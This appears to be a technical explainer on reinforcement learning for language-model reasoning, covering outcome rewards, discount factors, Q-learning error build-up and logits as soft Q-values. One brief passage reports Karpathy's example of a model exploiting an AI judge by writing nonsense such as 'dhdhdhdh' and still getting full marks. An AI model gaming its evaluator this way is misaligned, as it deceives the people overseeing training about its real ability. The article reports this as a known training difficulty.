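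Learning from outcomes can be much harder in other settings. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied agents that collect their own data as they learn. They found an algorithm for which the number of samples needed grows only polynomially when coverage is good. But they also constructed a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on d unknown numbers, where the number of samples needed to learn from outcomes is exponential in d. With a reward at each step, known algorithms need only about d² samples. For deterministic tasks such as text generation, the paper gives a simpler algorithm that minimises errors in the Bellman equation. A related idea is used in TBRM, a method for language models that its developers compared with GRPO.

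All these guarantees apply to algorithms that fit a model to the accumulated data, and GRPO does not do this. Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the likely cause is the algorithm rather than a lack of information in the data. If so, a method that assigns credit better could learn more from the same final answers.

### One bit per trace

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued the opposite in an October 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described a model that makes hundreds of attempts at a maths problem and then raises the probability of every token in the few that succeed, including any wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields a single number that training spreads over the whole trace. A person, he said, would instead review the solution and work out which parts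 went well. Karpathy still considered reinforcement learning better than what came before it, because models that only imitate people cannot discover their own solutions.

A right-or-wrong result carries one bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, and less otherwise. At a success rate of 1%, it carries only 0.08 bits because the result is so predictable. The correctness rewards in R1-Zero's whole training run therefore carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. By contrast, a single written solution of 23,000 tokens gives a model 23,000 targets to imitate.

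R1-Zero's results show that this small amount of information can be enough to greatly improve a model's performance. The base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, and DeepSeek attributes much of the later gain to abilities that were present before reinforcement learning. Selecting among existing behaviours takes much less information than teaching mathematics from nothing. Q-learning cannot add information to the rewards, because a Bellman backup only passes back what the final-answer rewards contain. It may still help because a learned value can combine results from many traces, while GRPO compares each trace only with its own group.

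Rewarding each step directly would provide more information, but Karpathy explained that this is difficult because developers often use another language model to judge partial solutions, and the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one case he described, a model seemed to have become perfect at maths, but it was writing nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh" and the judge was giving it full marks. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks for the same reason. A program that compares the final answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit.

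The leading open-model developers still used GRPO in 2026. For DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for different subjects, first on worked examples and then with GRPO. It then combined them into one model through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own traces and learns to match the experts' probabilities for each next token. The final model therefore received a detailed training signal at every token.

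## What the discount factor does to a final-answer reward

Each Bellman backup multiplies the value it passes back by the discount factor γ. The multiplication example used γ = 1, so the full reward reached the first token. Over thousands of tokens, even a γ slightly below 1 can shrink the reward to almost nothing by the time it reaches the first token.

### How much of the reward reaches the first token

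If the final answer is correct, the return from the first of T tokens is γ^(T − 1). The table uses the typical lengths for GSM8K (500 tokens) and for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME (23,000), with 1,000 in between:

| γ | Effective horizon | First of 500 tokens | First of 1,000 | First of 23,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 tokens | 0.007 | 0.00004 | about 10^−100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 tokens | 0.61 | 0.37 | about 10^−10 |
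| 0.9999 | 10,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

For a discount factor γ, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) tokens. A reward that many tokens away keeps about 37% of its value, and one five times as far away keeps less than 1%. Discounting is equivalent to an undiscounted task in which the trace is cut off after each token with probability 1 − γ and then earns no reward. The effective horizon is the average number of tokens the model could write before the cutoff.

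Discounting can make the gap between two tokens' values smaller than a neural network's prediction errors. In the multiplication example, the correct split raised the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. If the answer came 23,000 tokens later and γ were 0.999, the two values would be about 2 × 10^−11 and 8 × 10^−11. Exact values would still identify the better split, because the choice depends only on which value is larger. But a neural network that predicts values between 0 and 1 makes errors far larger than this gap, so it could not learn which split is better.

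The effect of a given γ also depends on what counts as one action. If each block of 100 tokens counts as one step, a γ of 0.99 per step has almost the same effect as 0.9999 per token.

### Why classical theory discounts and a trace need not

Many classical problems have no last step. Without discounting, a machine that earns 1 unit per step forever and one that earns 2 both have infinite returns, so we can't rank them by return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, their returns are 100 and 200.

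Discounting also guarantees that repeated backups converge. Suppose every entry in a Q-table is wrong by at most 0.5. The highest entry at the next prefix is also wrong by at most 0.5, and the backup multiplies it by γ, so the new entry is wrong by at most 0.5γ. Each update of the whole table therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. An error in an estimate k tokens ahead is multiplied by γ^k by the time it reaches the current token, which limits how much bootstrapping errors can build up.

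A reasoning trace always ends and has a single reward of at most 1, so its return stays bounded without discounting. The four-token table also converged with γ = 1. A mild discount would barely speed up convergence. With γ = 0.9999, each update is guaranteed to reduce the largest error by only 0.01%, so halving the error could take about 6,900 updates. A γ low enough to shrink errors quickly would also shrink the reward by the same factor for each token it is passed back.

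Yang and colleagues found that nearly all frameworks for training language models keep γ at 1. They suggest that a lower value could be a simple way to control length.

### Discounting as a length penalty

An attempt that succeeds with probability p and takes T tokens has an expected discounted reward of p · γ^(T − 1). With γ = 0.9999, a 5,000-token attempt therefore has about the same expected discounted reward as a 10,000-token attempt if it is 61% as likely to succeed, for example 49% compared with 80%.

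Generating n extra tokens is worthwhile only if they multiply the chance of success by more than γ^(−n). At γ = 0.9999, a 100-token check is worthwhile only if it raises an 80% chance of success above about 80.8%. At γ = 0.999, an extra 5,000 tokens would have to make success about 150 times as likely, which is impossible if the shorter attempt already succeeds 1% of the time.

A fixed penalty per token also favours short traces, but unlike discounting, it lowers the reward for failed attempts too. Suppose a hard problem takes 10,000 tokens and the model solves it 1% of the time. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, an attempt has an expected reward of 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, so the model does better by giving up at once. With γ = 0.9999 instead, the expected reward is about 0.004, which is better than giving up.

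This preference for brevity depends on a wrong answer earning 0. If a wrong answer earns a negative reward instead, discounting makes the penalty smaller the longer the model takes to answer.

Discounting also breaks the tie between the two splits in the multiplication example, but only slightly. The model needs three more tokens to reach 408 after the correct split, and four after the wrong one because it must first write the correct split. With γ = 0.9999, their Q* values are 0.9997 and 0.9996, a gap of 0.0001, compared with 0.6 under the current policy. If the model can skip the working and write "408" immediately, both values are 0.9999.

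### An experiment that discounted each token separately

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested several discount factors on traces of up to 14,336 tokens. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate long solutions by Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained it further with PPO on problems from the MATH benchmark.

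The model received two kinds of reward. The correctness reward came at the end of the trace. A right answer earned between 1 and 2, with more for shorter traces. A wrong answer earned between −10 and 0, with the largest penalty for the shortest traces. A trace that hit the length limit earned −10. The second reward was a penalty of 0.05 for each token in a 40-token sequence that the model had already written.

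The researchers expected the repetition penalty to work best if it reached only nearby tokens, since those had caused the repetition. They therefore gave each type of reward m its own discount factor, so the advantage of token t became

A_t = Σ_m Σ_l (γ_m)^l · r_(m, t+l) − V(s_t).

Here r_(m, t+l) is the reward of type m that arrives l tokens later. PPO has another parameter, λ, that can make credit decay even when γ is 1, but they set it to 1. The following scores, in per cent, come from runs that kept the repetition discount at 0.99 and varied only the correctness discount:

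| Correctness γ | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

TheoremQA tests university-level science and mathematics, and MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of academic subjects. With a correctness discount of 0.99, reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on all four tests. With a discount of 0.999, the model improved only on MATH500.

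The repetition penalty tolerated some discounting. With the correctness discount at 1, lowering the repetition discount from 1 to 0.999 raised the MATH500 score from 55.7% to 58.0%, although the AIME score fell from 5.0% to 4.6%. Even though repetition is a local fault, a repetition discount of 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 tokens, did worse on every test than 0.999, which gives a horizon of 1,000.

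A lower correctness discount γ also changed how the model reasoned. Yeo and colleagues found that the model wrote "alternatively," which they took as a sign that it was switching approaches, more often as γ fell. In one example, the model had to solve p(p(x)) = x for a quadratic p. It considered finding the roots of p(p(x)) − x, wrote that this "seems complicated", and looked for another approach. The first approach was sound, because p(x) − x is a factor of p(p(x)) − x, and dividing it out leaves an easy quadratic.

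The researchers think this happened because only the tokens shortly before a correct answer received much of the reward, so training undervalued the earlier steps that made the answer possible. At γ = 0.99, a step 500 tokens before the answer receives less than 1% of the reward. The negative rewards may also have contributed. A penalty of −10 counts as −3.7 from 100 tokens away but only −0.07 from 500 tokens away, so a model that expects to fail can delay and so shrink the penalty by starting another approach.

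### An experiment that discounted the whole trace

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used a discount to make traces shorter and kept accuracy almost unchanged. Their theory builds on an idea from the mathematician David Blackwell, who in 1962 studied policies that stay optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful traces have an average length of L, then for γ near 1 its expected discounted reward is approximately

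p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

As γ approaches 1, the second term in the brackets vanishes, and the policy with the highest p has the highest value. Among policies with the same p, the one with the smallest L has the highest value. The paper proves that any Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful traces. If there are finitely many policies, every discount factor between some threshold and 1 gives this result.

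The paper compares two policies to illustrate what happens below the threshold. One always succeeds, in three or four steps, and the other always stops after two steps but succeeds only some of the time. If the first takes three or four steps equally often and the second succeeds 90% of the time, the quicker, less accurate policy has the higher expected discounted reward when γ is below about 0.932.

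The threshold for γ moves closer to 1 as traces get longer. Suppose extra reasoning raises accuracy from 80% to 81%. If that takes 100 extra tokens, γ must exceed 0.99988 for the more accurate policy to have the higher expected discounted reward, and if it takes 10,000, γ must exceed 0.9999988. Ayoub and colleagues also derive a general bound on the threshold, but for text it is far too close to 1 to be useful because it depends on the number of possible prefixes. In practice, they suggest lowering γ until training accuracy starts to fall.

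Their method calculates one reward for the whole trace:

R = γ^K · (correctness reward) + (formatting reward),

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. Every token in the trace shares this reward equally, as in the exact policy gradient. The formula in the PPO experiment instead discounts the reward by each token's own distance from it, which puts most of the weight on the end of the trace.

The researchers trained with GRPO. Suppose A and D, the two correct traces in the earlier group of four, have 300 and 600 reasoning tokens. With γ = 0.999, their rewards are 0.74 and 0.55. Their advantages become +1.27 and +0.69 instead of +1 each, and the two incorrect traces get −0.98. Training still reinforces both correct traces, but it reinforces the shorter one more.

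With discounting, groups in which every answer is correct also affect training. If two of four correct traces have 300 tokens and two have 310, dividing by the standard deviation gives the shorter traces an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, however close γ is to 1. On easy problems, GRPO can therefore favor short traces much more strongly than the theory suggests.

The researchers kept this pressure under control in several ways. They used a KL penalty to slow the changes, because a model that changed too quickly could learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. They measured the penalty against a recent copy of the model in training, which they updated periodically. They also discounted only the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5% to 1%, because the model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from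 long numbers. When shorter traces would have left the discounted model with less training data, they adjusted the number of attempts to compensate.

They tested four models. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B come from Alibaba, Llama 3 8B from Meta and Phi-4 from Microsoft. In these results, the first number in each pair comes from training without a discount and the second from training with one:

| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Change in length |
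|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 | −13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 | −22% |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 | −22% |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 → 19.3 | 1,264 → 800 | −37% |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 → 35.7 | 1,060 → 708 | −33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 → 10.7 | 891 → 700 | −22% |
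| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 → 34.8 | 798 → 684 | −14% |

The GSM8K and MATH results are the most reliable, because they average three training runs with ten evaluations each. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there is fewer than two extra correct answers. For each discounted model, the researchers tried several settings and kept the one with the shortest traces among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. The results therefore show that a suitable γ exists for each case, but not that any γ near 1 will work. In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the traces and eventually reduced accuracy.

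### The case for and against discounting

The two experiments' results are compatible because the experiments differ in more than the value of γ. The PPO experiment allowed much longer traces and concentrated the reward near the answer, while the GRPO experiment gave every token an equal share of the reward and tuned γ to protect accuracy. Traces in the GRPO experiment averaged at most about 1,300 tokens, so it does not show whether the method would work on traces of 23,000.

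Supporters of discounting want models to stop reasoning when more effort brings little benefit. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) warns that if more attempts always raise accuracy, an undiscounted reward encourages a model to search indefinitely. Its example is QwQ, which produced up to 13 solutions to a simple problem before giving its final answer. The paper proposes multiplying the final reward by γ once for each reasoning token but does not train a model this way.

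Suppose each attempt takes 1,000 tokens and has a 30% chance of success, and the model can recognise a correct solution. Four attempts succeed 76% of the time and sixteen succeed 99.7% of the time. With γ = 0.9999, the expected discounted reward rises to 0.51 at four attempts, then falls to 0.20 at sixteen. The best number of attempts depends on γ, so the paper suggests training one model with several values of γ and pairing each with an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible". Users could then choose how to balance speed and accuracy.

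*SHAPE* (2026) divides the reasoning into segments and gives each one its own discount factor γ, which falls linearly from 1 to a fixed minimum as the segment gets longer. Each segment earns γΦ(after) − Φ(before), where Φ is a score for the text so far. A segment that raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.10 with γ = 1 but only 0.04 with γ = 0.9. The paper proves that a correct solution of any length still earns more in total than a wrong one. Plain discounting also ranks every correct answer above every wrong one when wrong answers earn 0, but the margin shrinks exponentially with length.

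Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, take the opposing view that training should not weaken the reward at the end. They argue that later tokens "must not be discounted", because a response often becomes right or wrong only when it is complete. They argue this even though a classical guarantee is only useful when γ is below 1. TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, limits each update so that the policy cannot get worse. In the version they analyse, an update can move at most (1 − γ)/(8γ) of the probability between tokens at any prefix. This limit is about 0.13% for γ = 0.99 and zero for γ = 1, so the guarantee then permits no learning.

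Li and colleagues prefer to keep γ = 1, give up the exact guarantee and treat the size of each update as a setting to tune, as PPO and GRPO already do through clipping. They consider it impractical to start with a lower γ and raise it towards 1 during training, because this would weaken the final reward exponentially and change its scale as γ rose.

The objection to discounting rests on an argument rather than an experiment. The PPO results are consistent with it, but the GRPO results show that a fixed, carefully chosen discount doesn't have to harm accuracy on short traces. GRPO also partly removes the problem of scale. If all the traces in a group have the same length, discounting multiplies their rewards by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A critic, however, must predict the small discounted values directly.

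Developers can also shorten traces by putting a length penalty in the final reward instead of discounting. In the PPO experiment, the correctness reward fell from 2 for the shortest correct trace to 1 for the longest. With γ = 1, even the first token of a very long correct trace receives a reward of about 1.

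## How errors build up over a long chain: the combination-lock experiment

With γ = 1, the terminal reward reaches the first token undiscounted, but so do the errors a neural network makes along the way. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) built a toy task to measure how these errors grow with chain length.

### A lock with up to 4,096 states

The task works like a combination lock. It has H states in a line, each with one right and one wrong action. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A program picks the right actions at random when it creates the lock, so the agent has to memorise all of them. The agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the end, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left.

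The network receives each state as a string of binary digits, 12 of them when H = 4,096. The order of the states is random, so the digits don't indicate a state's position in the line. A Q-table would need only 8,192 entries, and Q-learning could fill it in exactly.

The researchers compared two versions of DQN (deep Q-network), the method behind the Atari program. The one-step version used the ordinary Bellman target. The other used 64-step returns, so it needed 64 backups instead of 4,096 to cross the longest lock. Both used γ = 1, a network of the same size and 5 million training updates.

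Both versions learned from stored data. The one-step version's data included every action in every state equally often, while the 64-step version's data consisted of runs of 64 right or 64 wrong actions from random starting points. The one-step version did worse on these longer runs, so the comparison gave each method the data that suited it best.

For locks with H from 256 to 4,096, Park and colleagues measured the success rate and two kinds of error. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the squared difference between an estimate and its Bellman target. The Q error is the difference between an estimate and the true value. As the locks got longer, the one-step version's success rate fell faster than the 64-step version's. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's Q errors were much larger and grew with distance from the end of the lock.

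The success rate is an average over all of training, so slow learning also lowers it. The researchers measured the Q error at the end of training, so it is better evidence of a lasting problem.

They also tried smaller and larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network (a delayed copy of the main network that supplies the targets). These changes helped little or not at all. However, the runs were probably too short for the slowest target networks to solve the longest lock. By default, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the main network at each update, so a change takes roughly 200 updates to pass each link, or 0.8 million to cross all 4,096. At the slowest setting, 0.02%, crossing the lock would take about 20 million updates, four times the length of the run.

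### A small error at every link

Each one-step target contains the estimate for the next state, and therefore that estimate's error. With γ = 1, and as long as the right action keeps the highest estimate,

error at this state = mismatch with its own target + error at the next state.

By this rule, the error at the start of the lock is the sum of all the mismatches along it. If every estimate is 0.05 above its target, the squared TD error is only 0.0025, but the estimate at the start of the longest lock is about 205 too high. With 64 backups, it would be 3.2 too high.

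Random mismatches that average zero mostly cancel. If they are typically 0.05 in size, their total is typically about 3.2 over 4,096 links and 0.4 over 64. Large errors at the start of the chain therefore come mainly from mismatches that tend to have the same sign, which is why Park and colleagues describe the problem as a build-up of bias.

An error that affects both actions equally does no harm, because the agent only compares their estimated values. But in the first state, a wrong action wastes just one step, so the true values differ by only 1 point out of about 4,000, and the accumulated errors are largest there. The trained agent always picks the action with the higher estimate, so if it picks the wrong action in even one state, it loops forever.

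A low TD error can be just as misleading for text. Suppose a 23,000-token trace fails, but a critic predicts a 0.9 chance of success at every prefix. Each prediction matches the next, so the TD error is zero until the last token, where the critic is wrong by 0.9. The average squared TD error is 0.81/23,000, or about 0.000035, even though every prediction is wrong by 0.9.

Discounting limits the build-up because it shrinks errors from later steps along with the reward. If every step adds the same error, the total is at most 100 times that error with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 times with γ = 0.999.

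*Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a 2026 blog post, reports small experiments with a 257-parameter network, which is large enough to represent the true values almost exactly. On chains of 2, 8 and 32 steps, the errors were larger and less stable on the longer chains, although each result came from a single run. On a 64-step chain, with five runs per setting, the errors grew as the discount factor γ approached 1.

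A larger network approximates the updated values more closely, but it still doesn't guarantee that errors shrink in every round. Unlike a table, a network usually can't store those values exactly, and the approximation can enlarge the errors by more than the discounted backup shrank them.

### Taking the maximum of noisy estimates

The maximum in the Bellman target is one source of mismatches that always lean upward. Suppose several actions have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ. The average excess in the highest estimate then grows with the number of actions:

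| Number of actions | Average excess | Excess if σ = 0.01 | Backups until the total reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.006 | 177 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.012 | 86 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.025 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 4.4σ | 0.044 | 23 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of actions. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 50,000 times as many actions as the lock, but the excess is only about eight times as large. With γ = 1, however, each backup passes on the excess from the next prefix and adds its own. After 23 tokens, the estimate could be too high by 1, which is the whole difference between certain failure and certain success. A program can cap its estimates at 1, but many prefixes would then have the same estimate.

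These figures assume the true values are tied. In the lock, the right action usually has a much higher value than the others, so taking the maximum adds little error. In text, with γ = 1, nearly all tokens have the same Q*, but a network's errors for similar tokens tend to be positively correlated, which reduces the excess. A language model also gives most of its vocabulary almost no probability, and if the maximum covers only five plausible tokens, the excess falls to 1.16σ.

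In *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to train a Q-function for text from scratch, partly because the vocabulary is so large. With so many possible tokens and so few rewards, training on final results alone is unlikely to produce reliable values. They add that fine-tuning provides far too little data.

Double Q-learning, which uses two sets of estimates, only partly solves this problem. If the two sets have independent errors, an action overrated in the first is no more likely than any other to be overrated in the second. In practice, though, the two sets learn from much the same data and share some of their errors. The method also doesn't address errors that have causes other than taking the maximum. Both versions of DQN in the lock experiment used it, and the one-step version still built up large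 errors.

### A billion steps of robot data

Park and colleagues then tested whether more data could overcome the problem on four simulated robot tasks. In three of them, a robot arm had to arrange eight cubes or solve one of two button puzzles, and in the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. For each task, they recorded up to 1 billion steps of scripted, largely random behaviour, 1,000 times the usual amount. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and left out goals that might require behaviour unlike anything in the data.

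The main comparison used SAC+BC, a method that trains a critic by bootstrapping and keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. The researchers ran it with one-step targets and with n-step targets, where n was 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. They also introduced double SHARSA, which first chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and then chooses the actions to reach it. With 1 billion steps of data, the success rates in per cent were:

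| Task | One-step | n-step | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 20-button puzzle | 16 | 71 | 98 |
| 24-button puzzle | 16 | 36 | 72 |
| Giant maze | 33 | 91 | 74 |

With 1 million steps of data on the 20-button puzzle, the one-step method scored 17% and the n-step method scored 0%. With 1 billion steps, the n-step method rose to 71%, while the one-step method stayed about the same at 16%.

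Using networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the default size, improved results on some tasks but was not enough to master any. The researchers also tried transformers, ten Q-networks instead of two, lower learning rates, larger batches and training for five times as long. Some of these changes helped in the maze, but none brought a comparable improvement across the four tasks. The same standard methods generally improved on easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, when given more data.

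Value errors don't explain every failure. On the cube task, n-step targets made no difference, but a method that imitated the data using subgoals and no learned values succeeded 27% of the time. Park and colleagues conclude that a long task can also be hard because the policy becomes too complicated to learn in one piece.

### Park's hundred-step claim

In a June 2025 blog post, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, the paper's first author, Seohong Park, wrote more broadly that he believes current Q-learning does not scale to problems that need "more than (say) 100 semantic decision steps". He seems to mean meaningful choices rather than every small movement. The figure is his rough judgement, not a measurement. He also points out that AlphaGo, the Dota-playing system OpenAI Five and reasoning models all succeeded without one-step Q-learning.

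Park argues that policy-gradient methods suffer much less from this buildup of errors because they don't depend on a strict chain of one-step estimates. PPO can combine many actual rewards in each advantage estimate, which adds noise but reduces the bias. GRPO uses only the final results of complete traces, so it has no value estimates to accumulate errors. Averaging over more traces can reduce noise, but not a bias that every target shares.

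A commenter in a Hacker News thread with the same title, *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), thought Park had missed a bigger obstacle. The number of possible states usually grows exponentially with the length of the task, so a Q-function needs exponentially more data to cover them. The problem is easier for on-policy methods because they only sample states the current policy is likely to reach.

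This can't explain the lock results, because the lock has at most 4,096 states and the data covered all of them. But it is a serious objection for text, where almost every prefix beyond the opening of a trace is new. The two problems can reinforce each other, since a network makes larger errors on unfamiliar prefixes and bootstrapping then passes those errors back to earlier tokens.

### How far the result applies to language models

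A reasoning trace is much longer than the longest lock, and its values have a much smaller range. Across 23,000 tokens, a steady bias of 0.0001 per token would add up to 2.3, more than twice the difference between certain failure and certain success. To keep the error at the first token below 0.1, the average bias would need to be below about 0.000004 per token.

But the lock's random answers make it unusually hard for a neural network. Text has patterns a network can use, and a language model has learned many of them before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore give an early prefix a reasonable value before the reward has travelled back from the end. This could make the mismatches smaller, but we can't tell by how much from the lock experiment.

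Language models can also generate fresh traces, and the final result of a fresh trace can replace the chain of estimates as the training target. New data alone would not stop errors from building up, since the lock's data already included every action in every state. Park describes language models as a setting where developers can easily generate as many attempts as they want, so his claim doesn't imply that current training methods for reasoning will stop working.

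Wang and colleagues think fresh traces are taking more compute to generate. When a model works as an agent, its traces are long and generating them often takes most of the training compute, so discarding each one after a single update is wasteful. Their method reuses stored traces and beat GRPO by 2.7 percentage points on AIME 2024 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This fits Park's diagnosis, because the method applies one equation to the whole trace and so avoids the long chain of one-step targets. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, had already applied one equation in this way.

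*Q-SFT*, which presents a Q-learning method for language models, puts more weight on other difficulties. It argues that value-based methods have been hard to scale because they must make good use of pretraining and work with billions of parameters and large datasets. These problems would remain even if errors no longer built up.

Two methods from 2026 address long chains. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps the usual one-step targets but also compares states that are far apart in the same recorded attempt. The best result reachable from the earlier state can't be worse than the result of following the recorded actions to the later state and then acting optimally. The method penalises estimates that break rules like this, so it can learn from long attempts without assuming that the recorded actions were the best. It consistently beat both one-step and n-step learning on simulated robot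 tasks, though it took slightly longer to run.

*Limiting-Kernel Q(λ)* (Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from n-step estimates and uses the task's long-run behaviour to approximate the part of the future they leave out. The method beat n-step baselines in most of the paper's simulated control tests, particularly on long tasks. Long-run behaviour is a natural guide for a robot that repeats the same walking cycle, but less so for a reasoning trace, which never returns to an earlier prefix.

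Comparing distant states looks easier to apply to text. The method's main theoretical weakness is that random outcomes can bias the penalties, but adding a token to a prefix is deterministic. With γ = 1 and a single terminal reward, the rule requires the best achievable value of a prefix to be at least as high as that of any continuation. It could link two prefixes thousands of tokens apart in one update, but it would not distinguish between the many tokens that have equal Q* values.

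## Using the model's logits as Q-values: ShiQ and its forerunners

A language model already computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Q-learning also needs one number for every possible next action, so several researchers have tried to train logits to serve as Q-values. Most of them use a version of the Bellman equation with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. The penalty also breaks ties between tokens, most of which would otherwise have the same Q*.

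### Early attempts and the Q* reports

Han Guo and colleagues trained logits as Q-values for text generation in 2022. According to Clavier and colleagues, Guo's team used path consistency learning, a 2017 method that makes values agree along a whole path instead of only from one step to the next. Guo's version rewarded randomness rather than closeness to a reference model, and it kept a second copy of the network in memory to supply targets.

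In ILQL (implicit language Q-learning), Charlie Snell and colleagues instead added separate outputs, called value heads, to the language model and trained them on stored text. ILQL's regression penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes the estimate towards the best result among the tokens in the data, without taking a maximum over the whole vocabulary. To generate text, ILQL adjusts the original model's probabilities in favour of tokens with high learned values. *Q-SFT* points out that such value heads start from fresh weights, separate from what the model learned in pretraining. It trains the model's probabilities, rather than its logits, to act as Q-values.

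Public interest in the idea rose sharply in November 2023, when Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a possible breakthrough shortly before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters linked the warning to a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve grade-school maths problems. According to Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged the project in a message to staff. Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak" in an interview with The Verge but gave no details.

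The name Q* led many people to guess that the project used Q-learning, perhaps combined with a search algorithm called A*. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI now called the project Strawberry. Two months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. The company said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the algorithm. It has never confirmed that Q* used Q-learning.

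*From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument, based on the soft Bellman equation, that a language model's logits are already Q-values of a certain kind.

### The soft value of a prefix

Training with a KL penalty of strength β maximises the expected value of

R − β · Σ ln[π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the trace. Suppose we already know the action value Q(s, a) of every next token at a prefix. The best probabilities must balance high values against the cost of leaving the reference model. They are

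π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/β],

with

V(s) = β ln Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp[Q(s, a)/β].

The second formula makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the first formula for Q(s, a) and substituting the result into the penalised reward of any policy π gives V(s) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The divergence is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is optimal and V(s), the soft value of the prefix, is the best achievable result.

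With γ = 1, the soft Bellman equation is Q(s, a) = r + V(s′), where V is zero after the last token. The equation replaces the maximum over next tokens with a smooth, weighted average. As β approaches zero, this average approaches the maximum, and as β grows, it approaches the expected reward under the reference model.

For text, the whole chain of equations collapses into one formula. Each token leads to exactly one new prefix, so exp(V(s)/β) is the average of exp(V(s′)/β) over the reference model's next tokens, as long as no reward arrives. Repeating this step until the end gives the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's complete traces. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use this result for all tasks with deterministic transitions. If the reference model succeeds from prefix s with probability p, a fraction p of its traces contribute e^(1/β) and the rest contribute 1. The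 soft value is therefore

V(s) = β ln[1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1)].

The table compares a poor prefix, with p = 0.1, and a good one, with p = 0.9:

| β | V if p = 0.1 | V if p = 0.9 | Gap in V | Gap in V/β | Boost to the better prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.904 | 0.800 | 0.080 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.935 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 2.2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.989 | 0.220 | 2.197 | 9.0 times |
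| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 2.197 | 9.0 times |

As β shrinks, both soft values approach 1, matching Q*. But the policy formula divides the values by β before comparing them, and the gap in V/β approaches ln 9, or 2.197. The best policy therefore raises the odds of a token leading to the good prefix, relative to one leading to the poor prefix, by a factor of nine, the ratio of the two success rates (0.9/0.1). The soft values preserve this difference in success rates, which a hard maximum loses, however small β is, provided the estimates are accurate enough to show the shrinking gap in V.

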